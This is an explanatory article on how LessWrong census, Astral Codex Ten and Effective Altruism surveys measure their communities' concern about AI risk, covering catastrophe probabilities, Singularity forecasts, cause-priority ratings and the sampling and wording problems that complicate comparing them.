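# AI risk concern in LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and Effective Altruism community surveys

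## Who is surveyed and what they are asked about AI

Three long-running surveys record what people close to the debate over advanced artificial intelligence think of its dangers. The oldest is the LessWrong census, which surveys users of LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning. The ACX survey is for readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and the EA Survey is for people involved in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many people in these circles were discussing the risk of human extinction from AI years before politicians or newspapers took much interest. A person's own estimate of the probability of such an outcome is half-jokingly called P(doom). Some people use the term for extinction and others for a wider range of disasters, so a figure is hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

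### Three communities with shared members

LessWrong opened in 2009 as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias. Its founding texts are the Sequences, essays on probability and clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity. In the site's 2024 census, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, 15% worked in or studied AI, and 24% considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems do what humans intend.

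Astral Codex Ten, which Alexander called Slate Star Codex until 2020, covers a wider range of subjects, including psychiatry, politics, statistics and AI. Its readers need not be interested in LessWrong. Effective altruists compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI to find where an extra dollar or year of work would achieve the most.

The three communities overlap a good deal. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of respondents called themselves effective altruists and another 31% answered "sorta", while 33% called themselves members of the ACX community and another 38% answered "sorta". Only 46% gave a plain yes when asked whether they belonged to LessWrong itself. The overlap is proportionally smaller in the 2025 ACX survey, where 13% identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist and 12% as an effective altruist. But the ACX sample is so large that this 13% is 700 people,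 two and a half times the number who answered the 2024 LessWrong census.

Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023) reports that 48% of respondents to the 2022 LessWrong survey had also taken the ACX survey. Any agreement between the two surveys may therefore come partly from the same people answering both.

### How the surveys are run

Alexander started the census, according to the site's page on the series, *The LessWrong Community Census*. The forum's index of survey posts, *Surveys* (2026), lists him as the author of the results from 2009 to 2014. Several other users ran the editions between 2016 and 2020, and a volunteer who posts as Screwtape has run it since 2022. In the invitation to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, Screwtape says he does not work for LessWrong and asks people who feel only "rationalist adjacent" to take part too. That census ran from December 2025 to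 early January 2026. The index, whose newest entry dates from February 2026, lists no results for it.

Anyone who sees the link can answer, so the size of the sample depends heavily on publicity. Of the 186 people who responded in 2022, 172 did so in the first week. In 2023 Screwtape advertised in one place after another to see which worked, and 558 people responded, about three quarters of them through LessWrong and a sixth through the chat platform Discord. He put less effort into advertising in 2024, and the number fell by half, to 279. The share who had taken an earlier census rose from about 31% in 2023 to 52% in 2024, so a shift in the average answer between those years could come from people changing their minds or from different people responding.

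Alexander recruits respondents through his blog and its email list. In Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, he estimated that the questions would take 20 to 30 minutes and offered free one-year subscriptions to five respondents drawn at random. He uses the answers to learn who reads him and to test hypotheses, such as whether birth order matters. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, almost the same as the 5,981 in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024*. About 5,500 of the 2025 respondents let him publish their answers, with some questions removed or coarsened to protect anonymity. Outside analysts download this smaller file.

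The EA Survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to the EA Forum's entry *Effective Altruism Survey* (2022), and the research group Rethink Priorities now runs it. When Rethink Priorities appealed to donors in *2024 version of the EA Survey*, it had half the money it needed for the project. The survey is open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism, even loosely. In 2022, 29% of respondents came through the EA Forum, 21% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% through a link that another respondent had shared. LessWrong supplied 27 people, less than 1%.

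About 3,570 people took part in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024. About 3,000 people reached or answered the questions about causes in 2022, and about 1,850 did in 2024. In 2025 Rethink Priorities was planning a smaller interim survey for later that year and the next full survey for 2026.

| Year | LessWrong census | Slate Star Codex / ACX survey | EA Survey (answers to the gender question) |
|---|---|---|---|
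| 2009 | 166 | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | – | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 | 863 |
| 2015 | – | – | 1,911 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 | 1,160 |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 | 2,651 |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 | 2,111 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 | 1,621 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 | 3,245 |
| 2023 | 558 | – | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,981 | 1,916 |
| 2025 | – | 5,975 | – |

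The EA column counts only people who answered one particular question, so that the figures are comparable back to 2014. The full samples are somewhat larger.

### The questions about AI

| Survey | What the respondent gives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census | A probability, 0 to 100% | The chance of a catastrophe, from any cause, that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100 |
| LessWrong census | A date | "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" |
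| ACX survey | An opinion on AI, within a long general questionnaire | Alexander's 2025 results post links to the questionnaire but does not reprint the AI item |
| EA Survey | A priority rating, 1 to 5 | How many resources AI risks should get, from "not any resources" to "top priority" |
| EA Survey (2024) | A division of resources, 0 to 100% | The share for causes grouped as "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)" |

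None of the LessWrong or EA questions in the table directly measures P(doom). The global catastrophic risk question, which the 2024 results label "fixed" after trouble with earlier wording, covers nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as AI. The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, and someone who expects it in 2035 may welcome it. A figure from the ACX survey can be compared with a LessWrong probability only after checking in that year's ACX questionnaire that the item measures the same thing.

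The EA Survey asks about a fixed list of causes, but in 2020 Rethink Priorities also asked respondents which other causes should be priorities and sorted 442 replies into 41 categories. In the 2024 question on dividing resources, the longtermist share covers AI along with pandemics, nuclear war and anything else that affects the long-term future.

A respondent can give a high P(doom) without rating AI risk a high priority. Suppose a respondent, Ines, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 40%. She also believes that a few companies and governments will decide the outcome, and that effective altruists' money could remove at most a thousandth of the risk. She therefore thinks the money could lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.04 percentage points. She gives AI risk a priority rating of 2 and global health a 5, because she is confident that mosquito nets save lives.

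Now suppose Ines decides that the chance of catastrophe is only 3%, but that so few people work on the problem that the same money could remove a twentieth of that risk. The reduction is now 0.15 percentage points, nearly four times as large as before. She therefore raises her priority rating for AI risk from near the bottom of the scale to 5, the top, even though her P(doom) has fallen by more than nine tenths.

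Nobody can convert one survey's results into the other's, because a priority rating depends not only on how likely the disaster is but also on how bad it would be, how much anyone can do about it, and what else the money could fund.

### Means, medians and quartiles

Screwtape reports numerical answers in a compact form. The ages in the 2024 census, for example, appear as 32 + 10.1 (25, 31, 37) [n=274]. The mean age is 32, and 10.1 is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The numbers in parentheses are the quartiles, so a quarter of respondents are 25 or under, half are 31 or under (the median), and three quarters are 37 or under. The last number is how many people answered.

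A single extreme answer can pull the mean far from the median. In the same census, Screwtape asked for the number of interconnected rail stations in the Tokyo area, which Wikipedia gave as 882. The mean of the 242 answers was 103,306,511 because one respondent had typed 25 billion. Without that answer, the mean drops to 729. The median was 200 in both cases, because it depends on the middle of the ranked answers and not on how large the highest ones are.

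Because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, extreme answers distort their mean less than they distort the mean of an unbounded quantity, but the mean can still mislead. Respondents gave a mean probability of 14.2% that God exists and a median of 1%, because a minority of believers and agnostics pulled the mean up to a figure that reflects hardly anyone's view. A mean P(doom) should likewise be read alongside the median and quartiles.

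The 1 to 5 priority ratings leave less room for outliers, but their mean can still hide disagreement. The mean is 4 when four people all answer 4, and also when three answer 5 and one answers 1.

### Who answers

Careless or joking answers seem to be a small problem. In 2024 Screwtape asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, and 255 of 261 people answered 50. Only four people put the probability that the Earth is flat above 1%.

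The larger worry is self-selection, the bias that arises when people decide for themselves whether to join a community and whether to answer its survey. Screwtape gives an example from the same census, where 27% of respondents said they had written at least one post with a front-page tag, which marks a post for a general audience. He refuses to believe that this holds for LessWrong users in general, most of whom read and never post, and calls it "an obvious selection effect". People who write for the site are far more likely to fill in its census. If they also think differently about AI from people who only read, the census will overrepresent their views, and we can't tell from the answers by how much.

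Respondents to these surveys choose whether to take part, and a larger sample does not correct the resulting bias. Suppose a forum has 10,000 readers, of whom 2,000 worry a great deal about AI. If one in ten of the worried readers and one in forty of the others answer a survey, the organiser receives 200 replies from each group and reports that half the forum is worried, when the true share is a fifth. If more publicity then gets every worried reader and a quarter of the others to answer, the organiser receives 4,000 replies, and the result is still half. A random sample of 279 people would normally land within about 6 percentage points of the true figure, and one of 5,975 within about 1.3, but those margins apply only when respondents are chosen at random.

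Effective altruism has no equivalent of a national census, which pollsters of the general public often use to correct a lopsided sample. If too few young people answer a public poll, for example, pollsters can give each young person's reply more weight. Rethink Priorities says that nobody knows the true make-up of the effective altruism movement, and that its survey reaches far more people with moderate or high engagement than people who have read a few articles. More engaged people also tend to rate AI risk higher, so the survey's overall average is probably higher than it would be if everyone even loosely involved answered.

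None of the three surveys has a known response rate, because the invitations spread through forums, newsletters, podcasts and friends, and the organisers don't know how many people saw them.

Some people drop out partway, which further narrows the group answering the later questions. Screwtape tells people they are welcome to stop after five minutes of demographic questions, and the questions about catastrophe and the Singularity come much later. Of the 279 people in the 2024 census, 236 gave a probability of global catastrophe and 201 gave a year for the Singularity.

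Comparisons over time are also difficult because the surveys do not follow the same people. Rethink Priorities could not match roughly three quarters of its 2022 respondents to respondents in the 2024 EA Survey. Some had probably answered again under a different email address, while others may have skipped the survey that year or left the movement. The data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

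## Probability estimates from LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

In the 2024 LessWrong census, 236 respondents answered the global catastrophic risk question, giving their probability that something will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 38.7%. A quarter of respondents gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave more than 65%.

This estimate covers every possible cause, so it is not a P(doom) for AI, but it does set an upper limit on one kind of P(doom). AI cannot be more likely to kill 90% of humanity than all causes combined, so if the same people had also given a consistent estimate for AI alone, the median could not have been above 30%. How far below 30% it would have been depends on how much of the risk they attribute to other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The limit applies only to mass death before 2100. Someone who expects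 AI to take control from humans but leave them alive could have a P(doom) far above their census answer.

### A question that ran backwards

Before 2024, respondents had to give the probability of survival. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reported a mean probability of 67.6%, and a median of 80%, that humanity would reach 2100 without a global catastrophe. But by 2023 the question's heading was "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which suggests the probability of catastrophe instead. A respondent who saw a 20% chance of catastrophe would write 80 after reading the whole question and 20 after reading only the heading.

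The 493 answers in 2023 had a mean of 57.6 and a median of 65. Based on the question's full text, that median implies a 35% chance of catastrophe, only five points above the next year's median of 30. The heading alone would suggest that most respondents in 2023 expected a catastrophe and that their concern fell sharply within a year.

Screwtape noticed the mismatch while writing up the 2023 results. For the next census he added the word "not", so respondents gave the probability that humanity would *not* make it to 2100 without a catastrophe. The answers then matched the heading, but the sentence contained two negatives, and one reader asked him to rewrite it with none. Some people may have misread this version too.

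| Census | Mean chance of catastrophe | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 32.4% | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2012 | 28.9% | 20% | 10–45% |
| 2023 | 42.4% | 35% | 20–70% |
| 2024 | 38.7% | 30% | 10–65% |

The first three rows are the survival answers subtracted from 100, on the assumption that everyone read the question correctly.

How many people would have to have misread it in 2023 to explain the difference from 2024? Suppose that opinion did not change between the two censuses, that everyone understood the 2024 version, and that the people who misread the 2023 version held the same views as everyone else. The true mean for survival in 2023 would then be 100 − 38.7 = 61.3. If a share *f* of respondents followed the heading and gave the chance of catastrophe instead, the mean of all the answers would be

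61.3(1 − *f*) + 38.7*f* = 57.6

so *f* is 3.7 divided by 22.6, or about 16%. That is roughly 80 of the 493 people.

This is plausible, but sampling variation alone could explain the 3.7-point gap. With answers this spread out, two random samples of 493 and 236 people from the same population could easily differ by up to 5 points. The 2024 figure is also an imperfect benchmark. If one in ten respondents misread the double negative, the true mean that year was about 36%.

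There is better evidence of a change since the early 2010s, when the median was 20%. Because the question has a fixed deadline, the figure should fall over time as fewer years remain for a catastrophe to happen. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, a 20% chance in 2011 would have shrunk to about 17% by 2024, but the median rose to 30%. Misreading of the question in 2011 and 2012 wouldn't explain the rise. Most respondents thought survival was more likely than catastrophe, so anyone who confused the two would have made the group look more pessimistic than it was. But the people answering had changed a great deal by 2024, and the sample had shrunk from over a thousand to 236. The forum may have become more worried, or its less worried members may have stopped taking the census.

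### Which catastrophe people feared most

In the early censuses, Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One option was "unfriendly AI", then the usual LessWrong term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

| Likeliest catastrophe | 2011 votes | 2012 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 | 272 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 160 |
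| Nuclear war | 151 | 155 |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 171 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 137 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 99 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 49 |
| Asteroid | 46 | 43 |

Unfriendly AI was the second most common choice in the 2011 LessWrong survey, with 16.5% of respondents, and the third most common in 2012, with 13.5%. Most respondents chose something else in both years, even though the forum grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. The two pandemic options together received 26% of responses in 2011 and 31% in 2012.

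Respondents voted only for the disaster they thought most likely, so we can't use the votes to work out how much of the 20% median came from AI. Someone who put bioengineered pandemics at 8% and AI at 7% would vote for pandemics, and so would someone who put pandemics at 8% and AI at 0.01%. The votes do show that the 20% included other disasters, so it is a mistake to quote it as LessWrong's early P(doom) from AI.

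The 2024 results contain no such tally. Respondents that year often named AI alignment when Screwtape asked for the most important problem in their own field, but many of them work in AI, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would rank it against a pandemic.

### Dates for the Singularity

Respondents' expected date for the Singularity has changed much more than their estimated probability of catastrophe. The median guess was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011, when a quarter of respondents said 2050 or earlier and a quarter said 2150 or later. The upper quartile then stayed at 2150 for five censuses in a row, up to 2016. By 2022 the median was earlier than the first quartile had been in 2016. The median was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024, so the median expected wait fell from 69 years in 2011 to 16 years in 2024.

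In 2011, some people discussed whether the questionnaire had influenced the dates respondents gave, since the catastrophe question mentions the year 2100 and people who have just read a date tend to guess near it. Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses to prevent this, and the answers before and after the change did not differ significantly.

Screwtape attributes the later shift to progress in AI, since the large 2016 census came just before AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and its 2022 revival came around the release of ChatGPT. That progress probably explains most of the shift, but the sample also shrank by more than 90% over the same period, and the remaining respondents may have been more focused on AI than those who left. He was more puzzled by the spread of the forecasts. Forecasts of an event should converge as it approaches, but the first quartile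 moved from 2033 to 2032 between 2023 and 2024 while the third stayed at 2060.

People who doubt that the Singularity will ever happen can leave the question blank, so the median year is too early as a summary of everyone's view. In the 2024 census, 201 of the 279 people gave a year. Even if the other 78 all thought it would never happen, the median for the whole group would fall between 2040 and 2060. Most of the 78 probably skipped the question or stopped before reaching it.

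"Singularity" is a vague word for a forecast, and before the 2023 census one user suggested asking about expert work instead. Screwtape added a question on when AI will be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts currently do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median for the Singularity in the same census. About 30 of the 425 respondents gave 2023 or earlier because they thought GPT models could already do such tasks, and Screwtape conceded that the wording allowed this. Excluding their answers did not change the median.

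Some of the respondents' shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In the 2023 census, the median probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024 was 60%, but the company did not release it until August 2025. Screwtape later scored the 80 people who had answered all of a small set of checkable questions, only some of them about AI. Their average Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.213, slightly better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. The questions were few and may have been hard, so this result gives no strong reason either to trust or to dismiss the same people's guesses about 2100.

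### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

None of these figures can be taken to represent the opinions of Alexander's readers. In the 2025 survey, 2,397 readers said they did not identify as rationalists, and another 2,396 answered "sorta".

Any figure for ACX readers' views on AI has to come from the totals for the relevant question. For the 2025 survey, Astral Codex Ten links to these totals on the questionnaire page, under "see previous responses", and publishes individual answers in a separate file. The totals may not match that file exactly, because it covers fewer people.

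As with the LessWrong heading, a change of wording or scale can look like a change of opinion when ACX surveys are compared across several years. Unlike the LessWrong census, the ACX sample includes thousands of people outside the rationalist community who answered the same questions on the same form. An analyst could therefore compare them with the readers who call themselves rationalists without having to reconcile two definitions of catastrophe.

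### Polls that asked about AI itself

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk from advanced AI, surveyed specialists about AI. He sent his questions to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, to forward the questions to colleagues who had worked on long-term AI topics. Forty-four people replied, and none listed DeepMind as their affiliation.

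Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) covers two questions about the chance that the future turns out far less valuable than it might have been. The median estimate was 20% for this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

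The same 44 people answered both questions, so differences in who was recruited can't explain the ten-point gap. Someone who thinks that AI will probably go wrong, and that no realistic amount of research would have prevented it, should give a low answer to the question about research and a high answer to the one about AI systems. Anyone reporting a single specialist P(doom) from this poll has to choose between the two numbers. Neither is a probability of extinction, because both questions count futures in which people survive but lose nearly everything they might have achieved the same as extinction.

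In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, polled attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The published summary of the question doesn't specify a cause. Given who attended, AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the figure also includes engineered pandemics and anything else that could lead to either outcome.

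The attendees also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Of the attendees, 22% saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% did by 2035. These dates are much closer to the LessWrong answers about expert work than to those about the Singularity.

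| Poll | Event | Deadline | Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 (236 answers) | More than 90% of humanity dies | 2100 | Any | 30% | 38.7% |
| Bensinger, 2021 (44 specialists) | The future loses most of its potential value | None | Too little technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 (same specialists) | The future loses most of its potential value | None | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
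| Summit attendees, 2026 (59 answers) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None named | 25% | 34% |

The medians are similar partly by luck, because the same beliefs can produce answers ranging from about 12% to 25%, depending on the question. Suppose Tomas sees a 10% chance of human extinction before 2100, with 8 of those 10 points due to AI. He also sees a 5% chance of a disaster that kills more than 90% of people but lets the survivors rebuild, and a 12% chance that AI permanently takes over while leaving most people alive. He would answer 15% in the LessWrong census, which doesn't count a takeover without mass death. He would answer 22% at the summit, where the takeover counts but a disaster followed by recovery doesn't. Bensinger set no deadline, so if Tomas adds 5% for an AI takeover after 2100, his answer about AI systems would be 25% (8 + 12 + 5). If he thinks more technical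 research could have prevented half of that, his answer about research would be about 12%.

For the same reason, the gap between 30% and 25% in the table can't show that ordinary forum users are more worried than the people who lead the field.

Recruitment also matters, and its effect is harder to measure. Bensinger invited readers of the EA Forum to guess his results before he published them. One commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, whose own estimate for the question about research was around 4%, predicted a median of 6% and a mean of 14%. The actual median was more than three times as high, and the mean about twice as high. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the results was confused because earlier surveys of fairly similar groups had produced lower figures. The commenter thought that either people with high estimates were more likely to reply or something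 about this poll encouraged high answers. Bensinger had suggested that some respondents might have taken their numbers from a forum discussion of the subject, or leaned towards the known views of the person asking.

A similar objection applies to the summit. A person who puts the risk at 1% has less reason to build a career around preventing it, and so is less likely to become a leader in the field or attend a meeting about existential security. The attendees' 25% estimate reflects what people in those jobs believe. Citing it as independent evidence that the risk is high would be circular, since many of them took those jobs in large part because they believed it was high.

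## How effective altruists rank AI risk

The EA Survey lists about a dozen causes and asks respondents how much effective altruists should prioritise each one. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, give the five possible answers, which in short are:

| Priority rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The cause should get no resources |
| 2 | It isn't a priority but should get some resources |
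| 3 | It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities |
| 4 | It should be a near-top priority |
| 5 | It should be the top priority |

In 2024, AI risk tied for first with global health and poverty. Both had an average rating slightly below 4, and about 70% of respondents gave each a 4 or a 5. AI risk received a few more of the highest ratings.

| Cause, 2024 | Top priority (5) | Near-top (4) | 4 or 5 |
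|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 40% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 34% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

Biosecurity, here meaning pandemic prevention, comes close to AI in the last column but has less than half as many 5s. Most effective altruists think it deserves a lot of money, but few think it deserves the most. Animal welfare has more 5s than biosecurity but a lower average, because about 45% of respondents gave it a 3 or less. Opinion on climate change was also split, with 35% rating it 4 or 5 and 38% rating it 1 or 2.

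The 5s in the table add up to 106%, so some people must have named more than one "top" priority, and the 35% for AI may include people who rated another cause just as highly. The 2018 questionnaire told people to choose only one, but 16% chose several, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*.

### From 2015 to 2024

Effective altruists initially ranked global poverty far ahead of other causes. In .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% of respondents chose it as the top priority, while 9.4% chose the runner-up, research into which causes to prioritise. Eve McCormick (2017) reported that two years later 41% chose poverty and about 16% chose AI. By then, the share who wanted no resources to go to AI work had fallen to about 6%, from about 16% in the earlier surveys.

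Rethink Priorities' *RP Surveys+* (2022) notes that individual answers to the EA Survey cannot be made public. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the average rating for each year, but the percentages in the published reports give a rough idea.

| Year | Poverty: top | Poverty: top or near-top | AI: top | AI: top or near-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% | – | under 9.4% | – |
| 2017 | 41% | – | 16% | about 45% |
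| 2018 | – | 65% | – | 31–48% |
| 2019 | – | 62% | – | 44–49% |
| 2024 | 30% | about 70% | 35% | about 70% |

The 2018 and 2019 figures for AI are ranges that the reports give for groups of causes that included it. The wording and the treatment of "not sure" answers also varied a little, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. But AI's rise from under half to about 70% is far larger than these changes could explain, and most of it came after 2019. Poverty lost its lead but kept its broad support. Fewer people now call it the top priority, though at least as many rate it 4 or 5 as in 2018.

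Ballan's digest of the 2024 results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, shows that ratings for most causes rose until about 2020. Ratings for climate change, mental health and nuclear security have since fallen, and only those for AI and animal welfare have risen since 2022.

It is uncertain when ratings for nuclear security peaked, though. Elsey and Moss had earlier described ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security as rising steeply between 2020 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a decline in nuclear security ratings from 2020 onwards. Both accounts come from Rethink Priorities, and both show ratings for AI rising throughout.

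### Why the ratings changed

Rethink Priorities suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the movement's finances all contributed to the peak and the later decline. The pandemic's timing fits, but the share making biosecurity the top priority rose only from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, so it can't have caused a peak in 2020. The invasion is consistent with the rise in priority given to nuclear security that Elsey and Moss found in the survey of late 2022, but they point out that AI and several other causes also rose in the same period.

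Changes in funding could affect all the ratings together, because respondents rate causes by the resources they should receive. When donations are growing, people can easily say that every cause deserves a significant share, but when donations shrink, they have to choose. The largest shock to funding came in November 2022, the month the 2022 survey opened, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed. That may help to explain lower ratings in 2024, but not why the ratings for AI and animal welfare rose while money was scarcer. Rapid progress in AI is an obvious possible explanation for AI's higher rating, but the survey had no question about why people had changed their ratings.

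Individual effective altruists may not have changed their ratings of AI risk, since each EA Survey is a new sample. The share of highly engaged respondents, who tend to rate AI risk higher, grew between 2019 and 2022, although the rating also rose among less engaged respondents.

The best evidence that individuals changed their minds is old, from the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who had answered both. Of these, 36 (19.6%) had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8%) had lowered it from that level. A split that lopsided would almost never happen if people were equally likely to move in either direction. For poverty, 9 people raised it and 17 lowered it, a difference that could easily be chance.

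So some people did come to see AI as a higher priority in those two years. But the 184 had all stayed interested enough to fill in the survey twice, and anyone who had drifted away because of the growing attention to AI would be missing. The same problem affects Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, in which 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since getting involved, and 57% of those who had switched had started with global poverty. These answers also depend on people correctly remembering what they used to think.

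### Comparing two causes person by person

An average rating treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the wording of the answers doesn't guarantee. Elsey and Moss therefore also compared causes by the probability of superiority, which uses only the order in which each person rates them. For causes A and B, a respondent scores 1 for rating A higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating B higher. The probability of superiority is the average of these scores, so it is 1 if everyone rates A higher, 0 if everyone rates B higher, and 0.5 if equal numbers rate each one higher.

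Here are five invented respondents:

| Respondent | AI risk | Global poverty | Score for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Elif | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The scores add up to 3.5, so AI's probability of superiority over poverty is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Yet AI's average rating is lower, 3.8 against 4.0, because Elif's low rating of AI outweighs three other people's mild preferences for AI.

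In the 2022 survey, AI risk, global poverty and biosecurity all scored near 0.5 against one another, so the near-tie at the top isn't an artefact of averaging. Biosecurity scored about 0.67 against climate change, equivalent to two people preferring biosecurity for every one who preferred climate change. Biosecurity and global poverty each scored about 0.75 against mental health, equivalent to three to one.

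The score would be 0.5 if everyone rated AI and poverty equally, but also if half rated AI 5 and poverty 1 while the other half did the reverse. Elsey and Moss's count of each person's highest-rated causes suggests some division of this kind but also considerable overlap. In their count, 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21% only to "neartermist" ones such as global poverty, and 26% to at least one of each. The list had five longtermist causes and three neartermist ones, so longtermist causes had more chances to get the highest rating.

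### Dividing a fixed budget

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities ran a supplementary survey, which about 600 people answered. It asked what share of resources each cause should get. Elsey and Moss report these averages:

| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
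| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

AI's share here is 6.5 points below global health's, although the two were almost level in the ratings a year earlier. Views of AI may not have changed. Respondents can rate both causes 5, but shares must add up to 100%, so every extra point for AI comes from another cause. Someone can think AI is the most important problem and still give it less money, because paying a few hundred researchers costs less than distributing mosquito nets across a continent. The supplement's sample was also smaller and may have had a different mix of people.

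The ranking also depends on how causes are grouped. AI and the other existential risks together get 39.2%, well ahead of global health. The 2024 EA Survey used broader categories, and Ballan reports average shares of 35.0% for longtermist causes, 36.6% for near-term causes that help humans, and 24.3% for near-term causes that help animals. In the 2019 survey, poverty got more top ratings than any other single cause. But when Rethink Charity asked the same respondents to choose one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose poverty.

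Changing the wording of the question can reverse the ranking. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers a 2024 poll of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an effective altruist cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more "promising" than AI risk. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey at Rethink Priorities, objected that "promising" may suggest a young field with room to grow, and that people can call every cause promising without deciding which should get more resources. The poll's organisers agreed that the questions measured different things, but they also thought the two surveys had reached different kinds of people. Moss replied that AI still came out near the top among EA Survey respondents who worked directly on these causes. The EA Survey has a sample several times larger, and its question is more useful for deciding where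 money should go.

### Beliefs that go with a high rating for AI

Since 2022 the EA Survey has also asked whether people agree with several general ideas. Elsey and Moss report the 2022 results. Average agreement had barely changed by 2024.

| Idea (shortened), 2022 | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting projects with a low probability of success but a high impact is fine | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
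| Being roughly risk-neutral is right, even if it raises the odds of having no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most expected future value lies in digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |
| Effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

People who accept the first four ideas tend to rate AI higher and global poverty and climate change lower. In 2024, people who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to rate AI lower.

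These beliefs could support the case for AI work. If future generations count as much as people alive now, preventing extinction is enormously valuable. A risk-neutral donor values a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives as highly as saving ten for certain, and so will fund research that will probably fail. If most future experiences will belong to digital minds, the way people build AI affects nearly everything of value. And people who trusted mainstream experts had little reason to worry about AI when few of those experts did.

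But the survey can't show that the beliefs came first. Someone already worried about AI may find the arguments for longtermism convincing. The first four ideas also tend to go together, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.47, so it is hard to tell which of them matters most. They are much less related to ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security, although both causes also aim to prevent catastrophes, so concern about pandemics seems to depend less on philosophical views.

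One reader of the 2024 results asked why AI risk should count as a longtermist cause. Many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within ten years, and a threat to everyone now alive is reason enough to act, even without considering people who will be born a century from now.

Moss answered that the 2024 report doesn't classify individual causes in this way, and that people may support AI work for reasons other than longtermism. But he noted that those who rated AI higher gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category, gave less to the near-term ones, and were more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most. If they had rated AI highly because of the near-term danger, they might be expected to put their money in the near-term categories.

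The budget question is weaker evidence than it looks, because its longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks. Someone who cared only about people alive today but expected AI to kill them would reasonably put money in that category. The link with the statement about the long-term future is better evidence, because that statement doesn't mention catastrophes.

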